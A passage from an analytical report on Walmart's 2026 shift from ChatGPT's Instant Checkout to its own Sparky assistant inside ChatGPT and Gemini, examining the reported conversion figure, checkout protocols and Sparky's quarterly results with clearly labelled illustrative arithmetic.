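Teklits called the Google plan version 2.0 of agentic commerce and asked whether ChatGPT would now leap ahead to 3.0. Danker would not rank them. He said Walmart was working with both companies and the two services might or might not diverge. In November, McMillon had already called the ChatGPT checkout a simple beginning, so Walmart probably always meant to replace it with something closer to the Gemini design, though the low conversion rate may have determined the timing.

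### What Walmart would share

Teklits said Walmart had a great deal of information about its customers that Gemini and ChatGPT lacked, and asked whether it would share any of it. Danker said no. What Walmart learned in its stores and on its site and app "stays within Walmart," he said, and OpenAI and Google would personalize their answers using what people did inside their own products. Danker added that the companies would have to exchange small amounts of information to complete a sale. Gemini, for instance, would need the order's status to tell a customer it was on its way. Walmart would share this data only after the customer had explicitly agreed.

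This protects a customer's history better than it protects the purchase, because OpenAI already has the details of any order placed through its own checkout. Danker's description would also leave OpenAI free to use a purchase of vitamins, for example, to personalize later answers, since the purchase happens inside ChatGPT.

The Gemini design could keep more customer data on Walmart's side. Walmart's agent could use years of grocery orders to choose and display a suggestion without sending the orders to Google. But a suggestion can reveal something about those orders, as when a shopper buying a lamp sees an offer for the next size of diapers. Danker did not say whether Google could see what appeared in Walmart's window.

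## March 2026: low conversion and the end of in-chat checkout

Walmart sold products inside ChatGPT for about four months. On March 4, 2026, Danker told investors at the Morgan Stanley conference that the in-chat checkout was "a very temporary moment in time," according to Walmart's transcript. He said people would stop seeing it within a month and that Sparky would replace it, opening inside ChatGPT when a shopper tapped a Walmart product.

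OpenAI was retreating from the checkout at the same time. The Information reported that week that purchases would move from ChatGPT's product listings to the apps that retailers build for ChatGPT. According to Search Engine Land's *OpenAI’s big ChatGPT Instant Checkout plan just changed*, OpenAI had found that people researched products in the chatbot but did not buy them there, and only a few merchants were using the checkout. Shopify's president, Harley Finkelstein, said the same week that about a dozen of its merchants were using AI tools to sell. The number may have been a little higher, since Forrester's *What It Means That The Leader In “Agentic Commerce” Just Pulled Back* reported that a month earlier Shopify had put it at nearly 30. In September 2025, OpenAI had promised that more than a million Shopify merchants would be included.

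By March 6, OpenAI had confirmed the change. A spokesperson told Digital Commerce 360 (2026) that "Instant Checkout is moving to Apps, where purchases can happen more seamlessly."

It is unclear when the last shopper bought a Walmart product through Instant Checkout. According to Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce*, OpenAI quietly removed the feature on March 4 for both Shopify merchants and other retailers. But Danker spoke that evening as if people could still use it. OpenAI may have removed it in stages, or Danker may not have known it was gone.

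The conversion figure came out two weeks later, in an interview Danker gave to WIRED. PPC Land, a marketing news site, dates the article to March 18. On March 24 OpenAI published its own explanation in *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026) and announced that Walmart's new app was available to people using ChatGPT in a web browser, with iPhone and Android versions to follow shortly.

### What the conversion figure measured

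Danker told WIRED that the conversion rate for Walmart purchases completed inside ChatGPT was one-third of the rate when shoppers clicked through to Walmart's website, according to Axios and Search Engine Land. He called the in-chat experience "unsatisfying."

The conversion rate here is the share of users who bought an item that ChatGPT had shown them. One group could pay for it in ChatGPT, and the other had to follow a link to buy it.

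Walmart did not publish the rates, so this example uses invented numbers. Suppose 10,000 people see Walmart products with a link to its website and 300 of them buy, while another 10,000 see products with a "Buy" button in the chat and 100 buy. The conversion rates are 3% and 1%. Rates of 0.3% and 0.1% would have the same ratio, but Walmart would make very few sales by either route.

The difference in sales could be larger than the difference in conversion. Instant Checkout allowed one product per order, while a shopper on Walmart's website could add other things before paying. If the click-out orders averaged $60 and the in-chat orders averaged $30, the totals would be:

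- Click-out: 300 orders × $60 = $18,000, or $1.80 for each person who saw a product.
- In-chat: 100 orders × $30 = $3,000, or $0.30 for each person.

The in-chat route converts a third as well but brings in only a sixth as much, because its orders are also half the size.

The real order values might have narrowed the gap instead. According to PPC Land's account of the WIRED interview, products that sold well in the chat tended to cost enough to avoid extra shipping or small-basket fees. If the in-chat orders in the example averaged $90, they would bring in $9,000, half as much as the click-out orders. But televisions were available only by click-out, and a few of them would raise the average click-out order value.

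Some reports overinterpreted the figure. Goodwin, in *Walmart says ChatGPT checkout converted 3x worse than its own website*, wrote that moving the checkout into the chatbot "reduced conversion rates by about 66%." The arithmetic is right, since 1% is about two-thirds less than 3%, but "reduced" implies that the same products had sold better before Walmart moved them, or would have sold better if it had not. Danker compared two sets of purchases and did not describe a fall over time, and Walmart has not published the rate for any single month.

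The conversion rate also depends on how many people are counted in the denominator. Search Engine Land compared Walmart purchases inside ChatGPT with those made "when users clicked through to its website," so the click-out rate may have covered only people who had followed a link. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026), a study of households' web browsing, found that only 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions led to a visit to an outside site, compared with 31.1% of Google searches. People who follow a link to a shop are probably fairly interested in the product.

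Suppose, for example, that 10,000 people see a product with a link, 1,000 click the link and 30 buy. That is 3% of those who clicked but only 0.3% of those who saw the product. If an in-chat checkout sold to 100 out of 10,000 people who saw the product, its rate would be 1%. Comparing that with the 3% would make the checkout look a third as effective, even though it sold to more than three times as many people. Measuring both rates against everyone who saw the product avoids this mistake.

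### Limits of the comparison

Even with the right denominator, the figure does not isolate the effect of the checkout, because the two groups contained different products and some products are easier to sell than others. According to Modern Retail's *What went wrong with ChatGPT’s Instant Checkout* (2026), Danker was comparing "the selection sold directly inside the chatbot" with products that required clicking out.

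Suppose that ChatGPT shows people only car batteries and vitamins. Those who see a battery have usually asked for one, and 5% of them buy it. Those who see a vitamin have often asked about something else, and 1% of them buy it. Suppose also that the checkout makes no difference at all, so that a battery or a vitamin sells equally well in the chat and through a link. The two routes could still have quite different results:

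| Route | People who see a battery | People who see a vitamin | Total purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click-out | 5,000, of whom 250 buy | 5,000, of whom 50 buy | 300 (3%) |
| In-chat | 2,000, of whom 100 buy | 8,000, of whom 80 buy | 180 (1.8%) |

The in-chat route makes 120 fewer sales because it offers more vitamins. If it made only 100 sales, as in the earlier example, the checkout would account for the other 80 lost sales. That is 44% of the 180 sales those products could have made through links, rather than the 67% loss that the raw comparison suggests. If people on the in-chat route saw only vitamins, they would make 100 purchases, and the difference in products would account for the entire threefold gap.

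Danker's theory that supplement buyers had not set out to shop gives some reason to think this problem was real. If that was typical of the in-chat selection, many people who saw those products had no plan to buy anything, and a low conversion rate would be unsurprising with any checkout. But according to PPC Land, more than half of in-chat orders were in other categories, namely automotive products, beauty, home management, hardware and tools.

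The difference in products could also have made the checkout look better than it was. PPC Land reported that Walmart already knew one-item orders suited televisions badly, because a buyer who wasn't reminded to add an HDMI cable might be unable to connect the set. So Walmart probably chose pilot products it expected to sell well one at a time. People also tend to think longer about a $400 television than about a $20 bottle of vitamins. If the in-chat products would have converted at 4% through a link, a 1% rate in the chat means the checkout lost three-quarters of the sales. Walmart hasn't published anything that shows whether the difference in products made the checkout look better or worse.

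The shoppers may also have differed. Only some ChatGPT users could pay in the chat, and Walmart did not choose at random who saw which kind of product. Neither company said which dates the two rates covered. The pilot began around Black Friday, when people are unusually ready to buy, and Kaiser and Schulze had found that the share of ChatGPT visits that ended in a purchase was rising. If the rates came from different months, the comparison could favor either route.

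*Disentangling Answer Engine Optimization from Platform Growth* (2026), a study of a related question, shows how much a comparison group can change a result. It examined whether adapting web pages for chatbots brought in more visitors from ChatGPT. Between January and May 2026, visits grew 6.1-fold for the adapted pages and 3.5-fold for pages that nobody had adapted. Relative to the unadapted pages, visits to the adapted pages grew only 1.75-fold.

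Walmart gave no sample sizes, but chance is less of a concern because the pilot covered 200,000 products over several months and Walmart had enough orders to break them down by department. If only 300 people had seen each selection, the gap could easily be luck, since rates of 3% and 1% would mean nine purchases and three.

Finally, the conversion figure measures how well the checkout button worked. It may overstate the sales Walmart lost, because some shoppers may have used both ChatGPT and Walmart's own app. A person who saw a protein powder in the chat and bought it in the app that evening would probably count as a non-buyer, even though Walmart made the sale.

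Still, the two product selections would have to be very different to explain all of a threefold gap, and Walmart, which could see the conversion rates for individual products, also concluded that the checkout was at fault. The checkout probably did convert worse than links would have, but how much worse is unknown.

### How to test the checkout by itself

Walmart and OpenAI could have answered this with a test that randomly assigned each eligible ChatGPT user to one of two groups and kept them there throughout. When ChatGPT recommended one of the 200,000 products, the first group would have seen a "Buy" button and the second a link to the product's page on Walmart's website.

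Everything before that point would have to be identical, including the product's price, picture, description and position in the results. The position would need particular care because OpenAI's ranking depended partly on whether a merchant had enabled Instant Checkout. Without an adjustment, products with a button might appear higher up, where more people would notice them.

The companies would then count how many people in each group bought the product within a week, whether in the chat, on Walmart's website, in its app or in a store. They would also compare total spending, since the group with links could add other items to a cart.

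Randomly assigning the button should give the groups similar proportions of vitamin buyers, Walmart members and people who were only asking about their diet. Any difference in purchases too large to be due to chance would come from the checkout.

Testing more groups of shoppers would help explain the difference. One group could have a button and a cart that holds several products, and another could have a button and a link to their Walmart account. If the cart alone raised conversion to the level of the website, shoppers had no great objection to paying in ChatGPT. Neither company has published a test like this. Walmart changed the cart, the account and the payment system all at once, which may well have been sensible for a business in a hurry, but makes it hard to tell which had been the problem.

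### Explanations for the low rate

Danker put most of the blame on the limit of one product per order. He told WIRED that shoppers were afraid of getting "five boxes when they actually just want it all in one," Modern Retail reported. This would have put off someone with a shopping list, but it is a less convincing explanation for someone who wanted one tub of protein powder, which comes in one box however they pay. The fear of extra boxes therefore better explains why people might not have come back for a second product than why so few bought a first.

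Delivery charges might explain more. If the products that sold well tended to be expensive enough to avoid shipping and small-basket fees, the fees probably discouraged people from buying cheaper ones. Someone who wants a $9 bottle of vitamins may not want to pay another $7 for delivery. On Walmart's website, the same person could add the vitamins to a $60 grocery order. Extra costs were also the most common specific complaint in Baymard's survey of people who had abandoned carts. This explanation has the advantage of being based on what people bought, but cheap products might also have sold poorly because ChatGPT rarely recommended them.

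Danker also said that many customers already had items in a Walmart cart and did not want to pay for one more separately. He had told investors on March 4 that most Walmart orders come from members, and OpenAI's published specification for the checkout had no field for a membership.

This explanation makes sense for regular customers. But Danker told WIRED that ChatGPT was bringing in new customers at about twice the rate of search engines, partly because heavy ChatGPT users tended not to be typical Walmart customers, according to PPC Land. Two weeks earlier, he had told investors that Walmart probably already knew the people who would arrive from chatbots. Both statements could be true if most of these shoppers were existing customers but an unusually large minority were new. The new customers had no half-full cart or membership to lose. Walmart could test its explanation by calculating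 conversion rates separately for new and existing customers. If the missing cart was the main problem, the gap between the two routes should be much smaller for new customers.

Some people may not have wanted to give ChatGPT their card details. Walmart's site is familiar, and many shoppers have already saved a card there. The single-use payment tokens behind Instant Checkout protected buyers fairly well, but few would have known about them. Leigh McKenzie of the marketing software company Semrush, which owns Search Engine Land, argued that people still default to checkouts they trust, such as Apple Pay and Amazon's one-click ordering.

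The survey evidence for this is suggestive at best. In March 2026 Forrester asked members of an online research panel in the United States, Britain and Canada how they used chatbots and AI search tools. Among regular users, completing a purchase was the least common use, while asking general questions and researching products were the most common. But Instant Checkout was available only in the United States and from few merchants. Many of these people could not have used it, so a low rate of use does not show that they distrusted it.

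Etsy's experience is more helpful because its customers are less likely to be in the middle of a weekly shop, so they have less reason to worry about splitting up a grocery order. Etsy had offered millions of items through Instant Checkout since September, and a spokesperson told Modern Retail that it had not seen a large volume of sales. But ChatGPT had been a valuable source of visitors to its website. Etsy's weak sales suggest that Walmart's cart was only part of the problem. They don't prove that conversion was low, however, because Etsy did not disclose how many people had seen its products in the chat.

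Altman had acknowledged in October that checkouts on other platforms had run into trouble before. PPC Land reported that Meta had phased out checkout inside Facebook and Instagram by August 2025 and sent buyers back to merchants' websites. Meta said the change would give businesses more control, but that doesn't establish whether shoppers had disliked paying in the apps.

Instant Checkout also sometimes showed wrong or outdated product information. CNBC reported on March 20 that the feature did not always show real-time information about products, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI and Google Refine Early AI Commerce Strategies*. Forrester called inventory management "disastrously absent" from the plan. ChatGPT usually had access only to what a merchant's website listed for sale, so it could show products that were out of stock, or exclusive ones that the merchant had never meant to sell through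 a chatbot. OpenAI had acknowledged a similar weakness in a different tool in *Introducing shopping research in ChatGPT* (2025), which warned that the tool's new buying guides might contain mistakes about prices and availability and advised people to check the merchant's site.

Outdated information could lose sales. If ChatGPT lists a product at $25 and it turns out at checkout to cost $32 or to be sold out, many shoppers will give up. But ChatGPT could also show an old price beside a link, and a shopper who followed it would find the correct price on Walmart's website, along with similar products. Bad data would therefore have hurt both routes, perhaps the in-chat one more. This is the weakest explanation for Walmart's gap because none of these reports concerned Walmart's listings in particular.

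The Information's report suggested a simpler explanation, that people used ChatGPT for research and did not think of it as a place to buy. This probably explains much of the disappointment at OpenAI. It cannot explain Walmart's figure on its own, because the people who followed links had also been using ChatGPT, and they were three times as likely to buy. They might have been willing to choose a product in the chat but wanted to see the shop's own page before paying. That page would have shown them more photographs and reviews, the delivery date for their address and the rest of their cart, so this explanation overlaps with several of the others.

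The evidence best supports the explanation that conversion was low because of problems that came from selling one product at a time to shoppers whom Walmart's systems did not recognize. Danker cited these problems, the fees affected what people bought, and Walmart designed the replacement to address these problems. Distrust of ChatGPT as a place to pay is also a plausible cause, but nobody has measured its effect separately.

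### OpenAI's reasons

On March 24, OpenAI announced that merchants would use their own checkouts while it concentrated on helping people find products. It explained the change in terms of merchants' needs and said the first version of Instant Checkout had been less flexible than it wanted. Merchants that wanted a closer connection could build an app inside ChatGPT, as Walmart had done. The announcement included no sales figures and did not mention conversion.

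It also did not explain what "flexibility" meant, but retailers had been fairly specific. In October 2025 an executive at a large specialty retailer told Modern Retail that the checkout would need live stock levels, coupons, promotions, customer data, a connection to the retailer's loyalty program and in-store pickup. Digital Commerce 360 connected OpenAI's change of course to the difficulty of keeping store stock, sales tax and prices constantly up to date. An Etsy spokesperson said that an app could show merchants what shoppers were doing earlier in the shopping process, whereas Instant Checkout mostly provided data after a purchase, according to Retail Insight Network.

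Walmart's and OpenAI's explanations are compatible, since they describe many of the same missing features. Without a cart that holds several products, a merchant lacks flexibility, and a customer who orders five products gets five boxes. OpenAI withdrew the checkout before adding the multi-item carts it had promised. On March 19, Google announced additions to the Universal Commerce Protocol. *AI shopping gets simpler with Universal Commerce Protocol updates* (Gupta, 2026) lists a cart for several products from one store, real-time details such as prices and stock, and linked accounts that carry over member benefits. Google evidently thought these features mattered too, although it made all of them optional.

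Each company also had an interest in its own version of events. OpenAI was giving up on a product it had presented six months earlier as the next step in shopping, and "options" for merchants sounded better than a lack of buyers. Danker made his disclosure six days before Walmart launched Sparky in ChatGPT, and he contrasted Sparky with "a completely broken experience," PPC Land reported. A low figure for the old checkout made Sparky look necessary. That is no reason to think the figure is false, but Walmart had less incentive to publish details that might have complicated it.

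### The design Walmart had already chosen

Walmart had announced a different design with Google on January 11, when the ChatGPT pilot was less than two months old. On the same day, David Guggina told Kang that the OpenAI arrangement was in "very early days." So Walmart had settled on linked accounts, a shared cart and its own shopping service well before it publicly complained about conversion.

Walmart may have had some early results by then. The weeks from late November to early January include Black Friday and Christmas and could have produced enough orders to show a problem. But Walmart must have been working on the Google agreement for some time before announcing it, so low conversion probably strengthened a decision that Walmart had largely made already.

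Danker's remarks on March 4 support this. When he told investors that the checkout would soon disappear, he didn't mention how well it converted. He talked instead about what Walmart would gain from its own design, including advertising. Brands pay Walmart mainly for generating sales, he said, and Walmart can do that wherever it chooses which products people see and in what order. Walmart could make those choices in Sparky's window, but ChatGPT made them when shoppers used OpenAI's checkout. Walmart would therefore have had good reason to prefer Sparky even if the two had converted equally well.

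Kang described Walmart's January plan as letting customers build a basket and pay for it directly in Gemini. According to Axios' *Walmart expands AI-powered shopping with Google Gemini* (2026), Google's protocol would let AI agents complete the checkout. Leaving Instant Checkout therefore does not show that Walmart had turned against selling inside chatbots. Walmart was moving away from a checkout that another company controlled and that treated every product as a separate order from an unknown customer. The conversion figure comes from that kind of checkout and is weak evidence of how people would respond to paying in a chat window with their usual cart and account.

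The low conversion rate may have affected how quickly Walmart moved. A better rate would have given Walmart a reason to keep the old checkout running beside Sparky for a few months, if only to compare them. But OpenAI was closing Instant Checkout for other merchants in the same month, so Walmart could hardly have kept it even if the products had sold well.

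## Spring 2026: how Sparky works inside ChatGPT and Gemini

Walmart's replacement for Instant Checkout launched in ChatGPT in late March 2026. OpenAI described it as an app that takes people from a product they found in ChatGPT to "a tailored Walmart environment" with account linking, loyalty benefits and Walmart's own payment system. OpenAI's announcement did not name Sparky, but Retail Dive reported that Sparky powered the app. Walmart planned a similar arrangement for Gemini.

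Danker gave the most detailed descriptions of a purchase in two investor interviews, on January 13 and March 4. Both took place before the launch, so they describe Walmart's plans, and some details may have changed.

### A shower head and a week's shopping

Suppose a shopper adds dishwasher tablets ($14) to a Walmart cart on Monday, cat litter ($17) on Tuesday and coffee ($11) on Thursday. (The prices are invented.) On Saturday, with $42 of goods in the cart and not yet paid for, the shopper asks ChatGPT why their shower has become so weak.

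ChatGPT explains that limescale has probably blocked the shower head and suggests soaking it in vinegar. It also shows a few replacements, including one from Walmart for $24. At this stage, OpenAI controls whether ChatGPT shows any products, which ones, and in what order. Walmart has no information about the shopper yet. In Walmart's transcript of the March interview, Danker gave another reason to expect chatbots to pick Walmart often, which is that people trust it to accept returns without a fuss. That is sensible, but Walmart can't make a chatbot act on it. The shopper may choose another store's shower head, or may not need a new one if the vinegar works.

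If the shopper taps Walmart's product, Sparky opens inside ChatGPT. Danker said it "will take over the shopping journey at that point." Walmart now decides what appears in that part of the screen.

Walmart has to learn from ChatGPT which product the shopper tapped, and it may receive more information. Shopifreaks' *Walmart makes a second attempt at shopping with OpenAI* (2026) noted that the app's results differed slightly from those on Walmart's website and included more alternatives based on the conversation. Walmart would have difficulty doing that without at least a short description of what the shopper wanted, which Instant Checkout never sent. Walmart can also learn from what people type into Sparky. Danker said his team was "pretty obsessively" reading those questions to see which ones Sparky answered badly.

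The shopper then signs in to Walmart, which matches them to their $42 cart and adds the shower head, bringing the total to $66.

With Instant Checkout, the shopper would have bought the shower head separately, and the cat litter would have arrived in another box. If delivery cost $7 on orders under $35, the shower head would have come to $31. The combined order is large enough to avoid that charge. If the shopper belongs to Walmart+, the company's paid membership program, the member benefits also apply.

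Danker said in January that customers would receive "one box with all of those things together," according to Walmart's transcript, but that can't be true of everything Walmart sells. Shopifreaks reported that the new app included products that outside sellers ship themselves, without free shipping. If the shower head came from one of those sellers, it would probably ship separately, with its own delivery charge. The wider selection could therefore bring back two of the problems the shared cart was supposed to solve.

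A shared cart can also give people a reason to wait. Someone who normally orders on Sunday night may not want to order the cat litter on Saturday just to get a shower head. They might leave everything in the cart for another day, and by then they may have cleaned the old shower head with vinegar and no longer need a new one.

Sparky can now suggest things to go with the shower head, such as a $2 roll of tape for sealing the joint, which would bring the total to $68. Walmart chooses these suggestions and their order based on what the shopper has bought online and in stores, and it can sell advertising there. The shopper would probably have to go back to ChatGPT to compare the shower head with one from another store.

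Sparky also has to make good suggestions. EMARKETER's *Walmart launches ChatGPT app, powered by Sparky* warned that the assistant was "not yet fully reliable," which could make it harder for Walmart to keep the new customers ChatGPT sends. A shopper who buys the wrong tape on Sparky's advice may not ask it again.

Customers pay through Walmart's own system, according to The Paypers' *Walmart drops OpenAI checkout and deploys Sparky on AI platforms*. A regular customer can presumably use a card already saved there, so OpenAI no longer has to collect card details or arrange a single-use token. The chatbot may still receive updates on the order.

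The shower head is in the same cart that appears in Walmart's app, so the shopper can close ChatGPT on Saturday without paying and finish the order in the app on Sunday.

### Signing in

Danker describes the customer as already logged in after the tap, but the first time, the customer has to link the two accounts. This step is probably where Walmart is most likely to lose people who wanted the product.

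Google's *Get help with your shopping in Gemini Apps* describes how shoppers link their accounts with participating retailers. It doesn't mention Walmart, whose screens may differ. After pressing a "Buy" button, the shopper may see a request to link a retailer's account. The shopper reads a list of permissions, agrees, signs in or creates an account, and accepts again on a final screen.

Those permissions let Google see the shopper's loyalty information and manage their orders, which goes beyond the order updates Danker had mentioned in January. Walmart may have settled on narrower permissions for its own customers.

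Existing Walmart customers have to remember a password, but signing in gives them their cart and membership. New customers have no cart to recover and have to create an account, a common reason people gave for abandoning purchases in Baymard's survey. Danker said ChatGPT was better than search engines at bringing in new customers, so the sign-in may deter some of the people Walmart most wants to reach.

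Simple arithmetic shows how much the rest of the process has to make up for this:

required improvement = 1 ÷ (1 − share who leave at sign-in)

Suppose 1,000 people tap a Walmart product and 100 of them would buy it if they didn't have to sign in. If 30% leave at the sign-in screen, 700 remain. To make the same 100 sales, Walmart needs 14.3% of them to buy, which is 1.43 times the original 10%. If half leave, the rate among the rest has to double. Some of this increase would happen anyway, because the people who leave are probably less eager to buy than those who stay. The shared cart, the membership benefits and Sparky's suggestions would have to produce the rest.

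The loss should shrink as people come back, since a linked account can stay linked. Google lets users review their connections at any time, though most presumably won't. Early results would therefore understate how well the arrangement works after more customers have signed in.

Google also offers retailers a shorter process, in which people connect an existing account, or create one from their Google profile, without leaving Google's screens. Google's *Identity linking* says that not sending people to another website "can increase conversion rates," but gives no figure. Walmart has not published the share of shoppers who give up at sign-in, either.

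### Apps in ChatGPT

Walmart's window in ChatGPT is the kind of app Altman described in October 2025, when he said partner companies should be able to control part of the screen. OpenAI built its app system on the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Walmart was already using to connect its own agents to data.

A company that makes a ChatGPT app runs a server with functions ChatGPT can call, such as searching for a product or adding it to a cart. ChatGPT determines when to call one and sends the necessary details. The server returns the result, which can include a small web page that ChatGPT displays in the conversation. The company designs that page, and OpenAI controls everything around it.

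According to Shopifreaks, people could use Walmart's app to search for products, compare them and fill a cart without leaving the chat.

OpenAI kept ACP, the standard behind Instant Checkout, and gave it a larger role in product discovery. Merchants can use it to send ChatGPT their product data and promotions, while an app or the merchant's own website handles the sale.

### The Universal Commerce Protocol

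In Gemini, Walmart planned to use Google's Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which Google describes as an open protocol that standardizes how an AI agent and a merchant's systems exchange information. Slides by Handa (2026), hosted by the web standards body W3C, show the assistant and the retailer each with a profile of the functions it supports. A retailer can use its profile to offer some functions and leave out others.

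UCP's *Core concepts* describes the main functions. The shower head order might use them like this:

- Catalog: Gemini searches Walmart's products for shower heads, or looks up one in particular.
- Identity linking: the shopper signs in to Walmart and gives Google permission to act on the account. This uses OAuth, a common method that doesn't require giving Google the Walmart password.
- Cart: the shower head joins the tablets, cat litter and coffee before the shopper starts to pay.
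- Checkout: Walmart's systems work out the total and complete the purchase.
- Order: Walmart reports what happens next, such as when the package ships.

Handa's slides list only checkout, payment and orders in the January 2026 release, with catalog, cart and identity linking in the April release. So when Walmart promised linked accounts and combined carts in January, the standard seems to have lacked the functions the plan most needed. Walmart and Google could have built their own versions, but the missing functions may be one reason the launch was still some months away.

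UCP also leaves open who runs the checkout. Google's *Checkout Integration* describes a "native" version, in which Google displays the checkout and completes the purchase by exchanging messages with the retailer's servers. The retailer is still the merchant of record. This version is very similar to Instant Checkout.

Google also allows an "embedded" version, in which the retailer's own web checkout appears in a frame inside Google's product. According to Google's *Embedded checkout*, the retailer can still let Google handle particular tasks, such as choosing a saved address or card. The retailer creates the order, and the UCP specification calls the process "business-controlled." Google's *How to start UCP integration in Merchant Center* also includes an option that skips checkout on Google and only transfers the shopper's cart to the retailer, where the shopper pays.

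Walmart has not said which version it uses. Danker's "window inside of Gemini" sounds most like the embedded one, though a window in which Sparky recommends other products would be more than a checkout page. Under Google's instructions, retailers offering checkout on Google must build the native version and can add the embedded one for complicated products or special branding. Unless Walmart negotiated an exception, it may have had to build both.

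UCP differs from ACP, as OpenAI used it for Instant Checkout, mainly in having a standard way for a retailer to show its own checkout inside the assistant. ChatGPT always displayed the Instant Checkout screen itself, so Walmart had to leave Instant Checkout and build an app to get its own screen. A retailer that adopts UCP may still have a checkout that Google displays.

### The rollout

Shopifreaks reported the launch of the ChatGPT app on March 23, a day before OpenAI announced it. The app initially worked only in web browsers.

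Walmart first offered Sparky in ChatGPT to paying ChatGPT users and expected to include free users later in the spring, according to The Paypers. OpenAI didn't mention this restriction when it announced that ChatGPT's improved product search and comparisons would reach free and paid users that week. Some people on the free plan could therefore probably see Walmart products before they could open Sparky.

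Walmart's app in ChatGPT offered a wider selection than the 200,000 products in the old pilot, including the goods from outside sellers that Shopifreaks described. Walmart had planned to leave those sellers out of Gemini at first, along with fresh and frozen food, so a shopper might have found a product in ChatGPT that was missing from Walmart's service in Gemini.

Kang reported that Walmart planned to offer the service on both Gemini's website and its mobile app. By late March, Walmart planned to launch it in April, according to The Paypers, but it is unclear exactly when shoppers could first use it.

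Google's general rules, which give some idea of who was eligible, require people shopping with Gemini to be at least 18, use a personal Google account and keep their Gemini history switched on. Google lists 21 countries where Gemini can help with shopping, but Walmart had said its service would begin in the United States. Google also restricts some products, including those that require an ID check, such as alcohol and tobacco.

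In May, Google announced Universal Cart, a feature that could complicate Walmart's plan. Google's *How we’re helping retailers thrive with new Universal Commerce Protocol features* (2026) describes a cart that holds products from several retailers and works across Google's services, including Search and Gemini. Shoppers can pay with Google Pay at many stores or transfer their items to a retailer's website. Google named Walmart among the retailers where people could "soon" try these features, but didn't say whether Walmart would accept Google Pay, transfers or both.

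The shopper in the example could then have two carts, one at Walmart with the cat litter and one at Google with the shower head. Paying with Google Pay might again mean two orders. Moving the shower head to the Walmart cart could combine them, but would add a step. Google's cart is convenient for someone who buys from five stores, while Walmart's is better for someone who buys nearly everything at Walmart, so each company understandably prefers its own.

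In March, Walmart was also discussing a version of Sparky for Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, The Paypers reported. On October 21, Walmart introduced Agent Profiles, a Walmart Agent Gateway and new terms for AI agents in *Making It Possible for Agents to Shop on Behalf of Customers* (2026). Walmart said these would give people who shop through AI assistants more transparency, security, control and convenience. A common gateway and set of terms would be especially useful if Walmart expected many assistants to place orders, since negotiating a separate arrangement for each would be slow.

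### Whether Sparky converts better

Walmart has not published a conversion rate for Sparky inside ChatGPT or Gemini, so it is unclear whether the new arrangement sells more than Instant Checkout did, though it would be surprising if it sold less.

Instant Checkout's conversion rate was also easy to beat. Products sold through ordinary links to Walmart's website had already converted three times as well. A customer who follows a link can also use a saved card, a membership and an existing cart, and may already be signed in. If Walmart had wanted only a higher conversion rate, it could have kept the links without building an app.

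Danker argued that links interrupt people. A shopper who clicks one leaves the conversation for a different site, which often opens with a request to accept cookies. "Unless you're shopping for cookies, that was not the right answer," he told investors. His complaint is reasonable, but a request to link an account also interrupts shoppers, and it takes longer to deal with than a cookie notice. Sparky's advantage over links probably depends on how many shoppers have already linked their accounts.

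The shared cart will make any future figure harder to interpret. In the example, ChatGPT led to the sale of a $24 shower head and Sparky to a $2 roll of tape, but the whole order came to $68. Crediting ChatGPT with the full amount would include $42 of goods that were in the cart before the shopper asked about the shower.

The conversion rate has the same problem. Suppose 100 people open Sparky inside ChatGPT, and 30 of them have full carts they already planned to pay for that weekend. If those 30 remove the product they tapped and pay for the rest in Sparky's window, Walmart could report a conversion rate of 30% even though nobody bought what ChatGPT recommended.

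Counting only purchases completed inside ChatGPT would cause the opposite error, because it would miss a shopper who added the shower head on Saturday and paid in Walmart's app on Sunday. Counting everyone who bought the recommended product within a week, wherever they paid, would avoid both errors.

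## February to November 2026: Sparky's reported results and who earns from a sale

From February 2026, Walmart gave investors quarterly figures on how many people used Sparky or how much they bought. The February figures cover Sparky in Walmart's own app, because it did not reach ChatGPT until late March. The later figures, as reported, do not show separate results for ChatGPT or Gemini.

### The figures, quarter by quarter

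On February 19, John Furner, who had succeeded Doug McMillon as chief executive, gave the first figure on order size in Walmart's *Q4 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). He said customers who used Sparky had an average order value about 35% higher than those who did not. David Guggina, by then head of Walmart U.S., added that roughly half of the app's users had used Sparky. That could include anyone who had pressed the Sparky button once since June 2025, so the number of regular users may have been much smaller.

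The next day, in Walmart's *Q4 FY26 Buyside Investor Call* (2026), John David Rainey described the same 35% as an increase in "overall spend," which is a different measure from average order value. If a customer goes from four $50 orders a month to three $70 orders, average order value rises 40%, but monthly spending rises only 5%, from $200 to $210. Rainey was probably speaking loosely, since the analyst interviewing him went back to calling it a lift in the average ticket.

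In May, Furner reported that Sparky's weekly active users had more than doubled in a quarter, according to Barchart's *Walmart Q1 Earnings Call Highlights*. He also said that its response quality had improved by 40% that year. EarningsBeat, a site that summarizes earnings calls, quoted Walmart as saying that people had bought more than four times as many units through Sparky as in the previous quarter. If both figures are right, the average weekly user was buying about twice as many units through Sparky as before. Neither figure came with a starting number.

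In StatementDog's transcript of the August earnings call, *沃爾瑪 (WMT) 2027 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, Furner said the number of customers using Sparky was up 70% from a year earlier, and that they spent 40% more per order than other customers. The yearly growth may be lower than the quarterly growth reported in May because May's figure counted weekly users, while August's apparently counted customers more broadly. Many people may have tried the new button in the summer of 2025 and only later made a habit of it.

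On November 19, Furner said that US use of Sparky had more than doubled from a year earlier and that its users' baskets were 40% larger, according to the Chinese financial news service 格隆汇, in *沃尔玛：AI购物智能体正推动购物篮规模扩大* (2026). The 40% probably refers to dollars, as in August, but it could refer to the number of items.

| Results announced | Use of Sparky | Users' orders compared with other customers' | Growth in Walmart's US online sales |
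|---|---|---|---|
| February | About half of app users had tried it | Average order value about 35% higher | 27% |
| May | Weekly users more than doubled in a quarter | – | Above 20% |
| August | Customers using it up 70% in a year | 40% more spent per order | 24% |
| November | US use more than doubled in a year | Baskets 40% larger | 23% |

Sparky's effect is hard to judge from Walmart's overall results because much larger factors affected them. In the quarter announced in August, operating income rose 28.8% to $9.4 billion, Retail Dive reported, but refunds of import tariffs accounted for a good part of the increase. In the following quarter, sales rose 5.2% to $188.8 billion while net income fell from $6.14 billion to $4.94 billion, according to the Associated Press's *Walmart raises its outlook for the year for the 3rd time* (2026). Price caps on some Medicare drugs held back sales growth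 in both quarters.

### Did Sparky make the orders larger?

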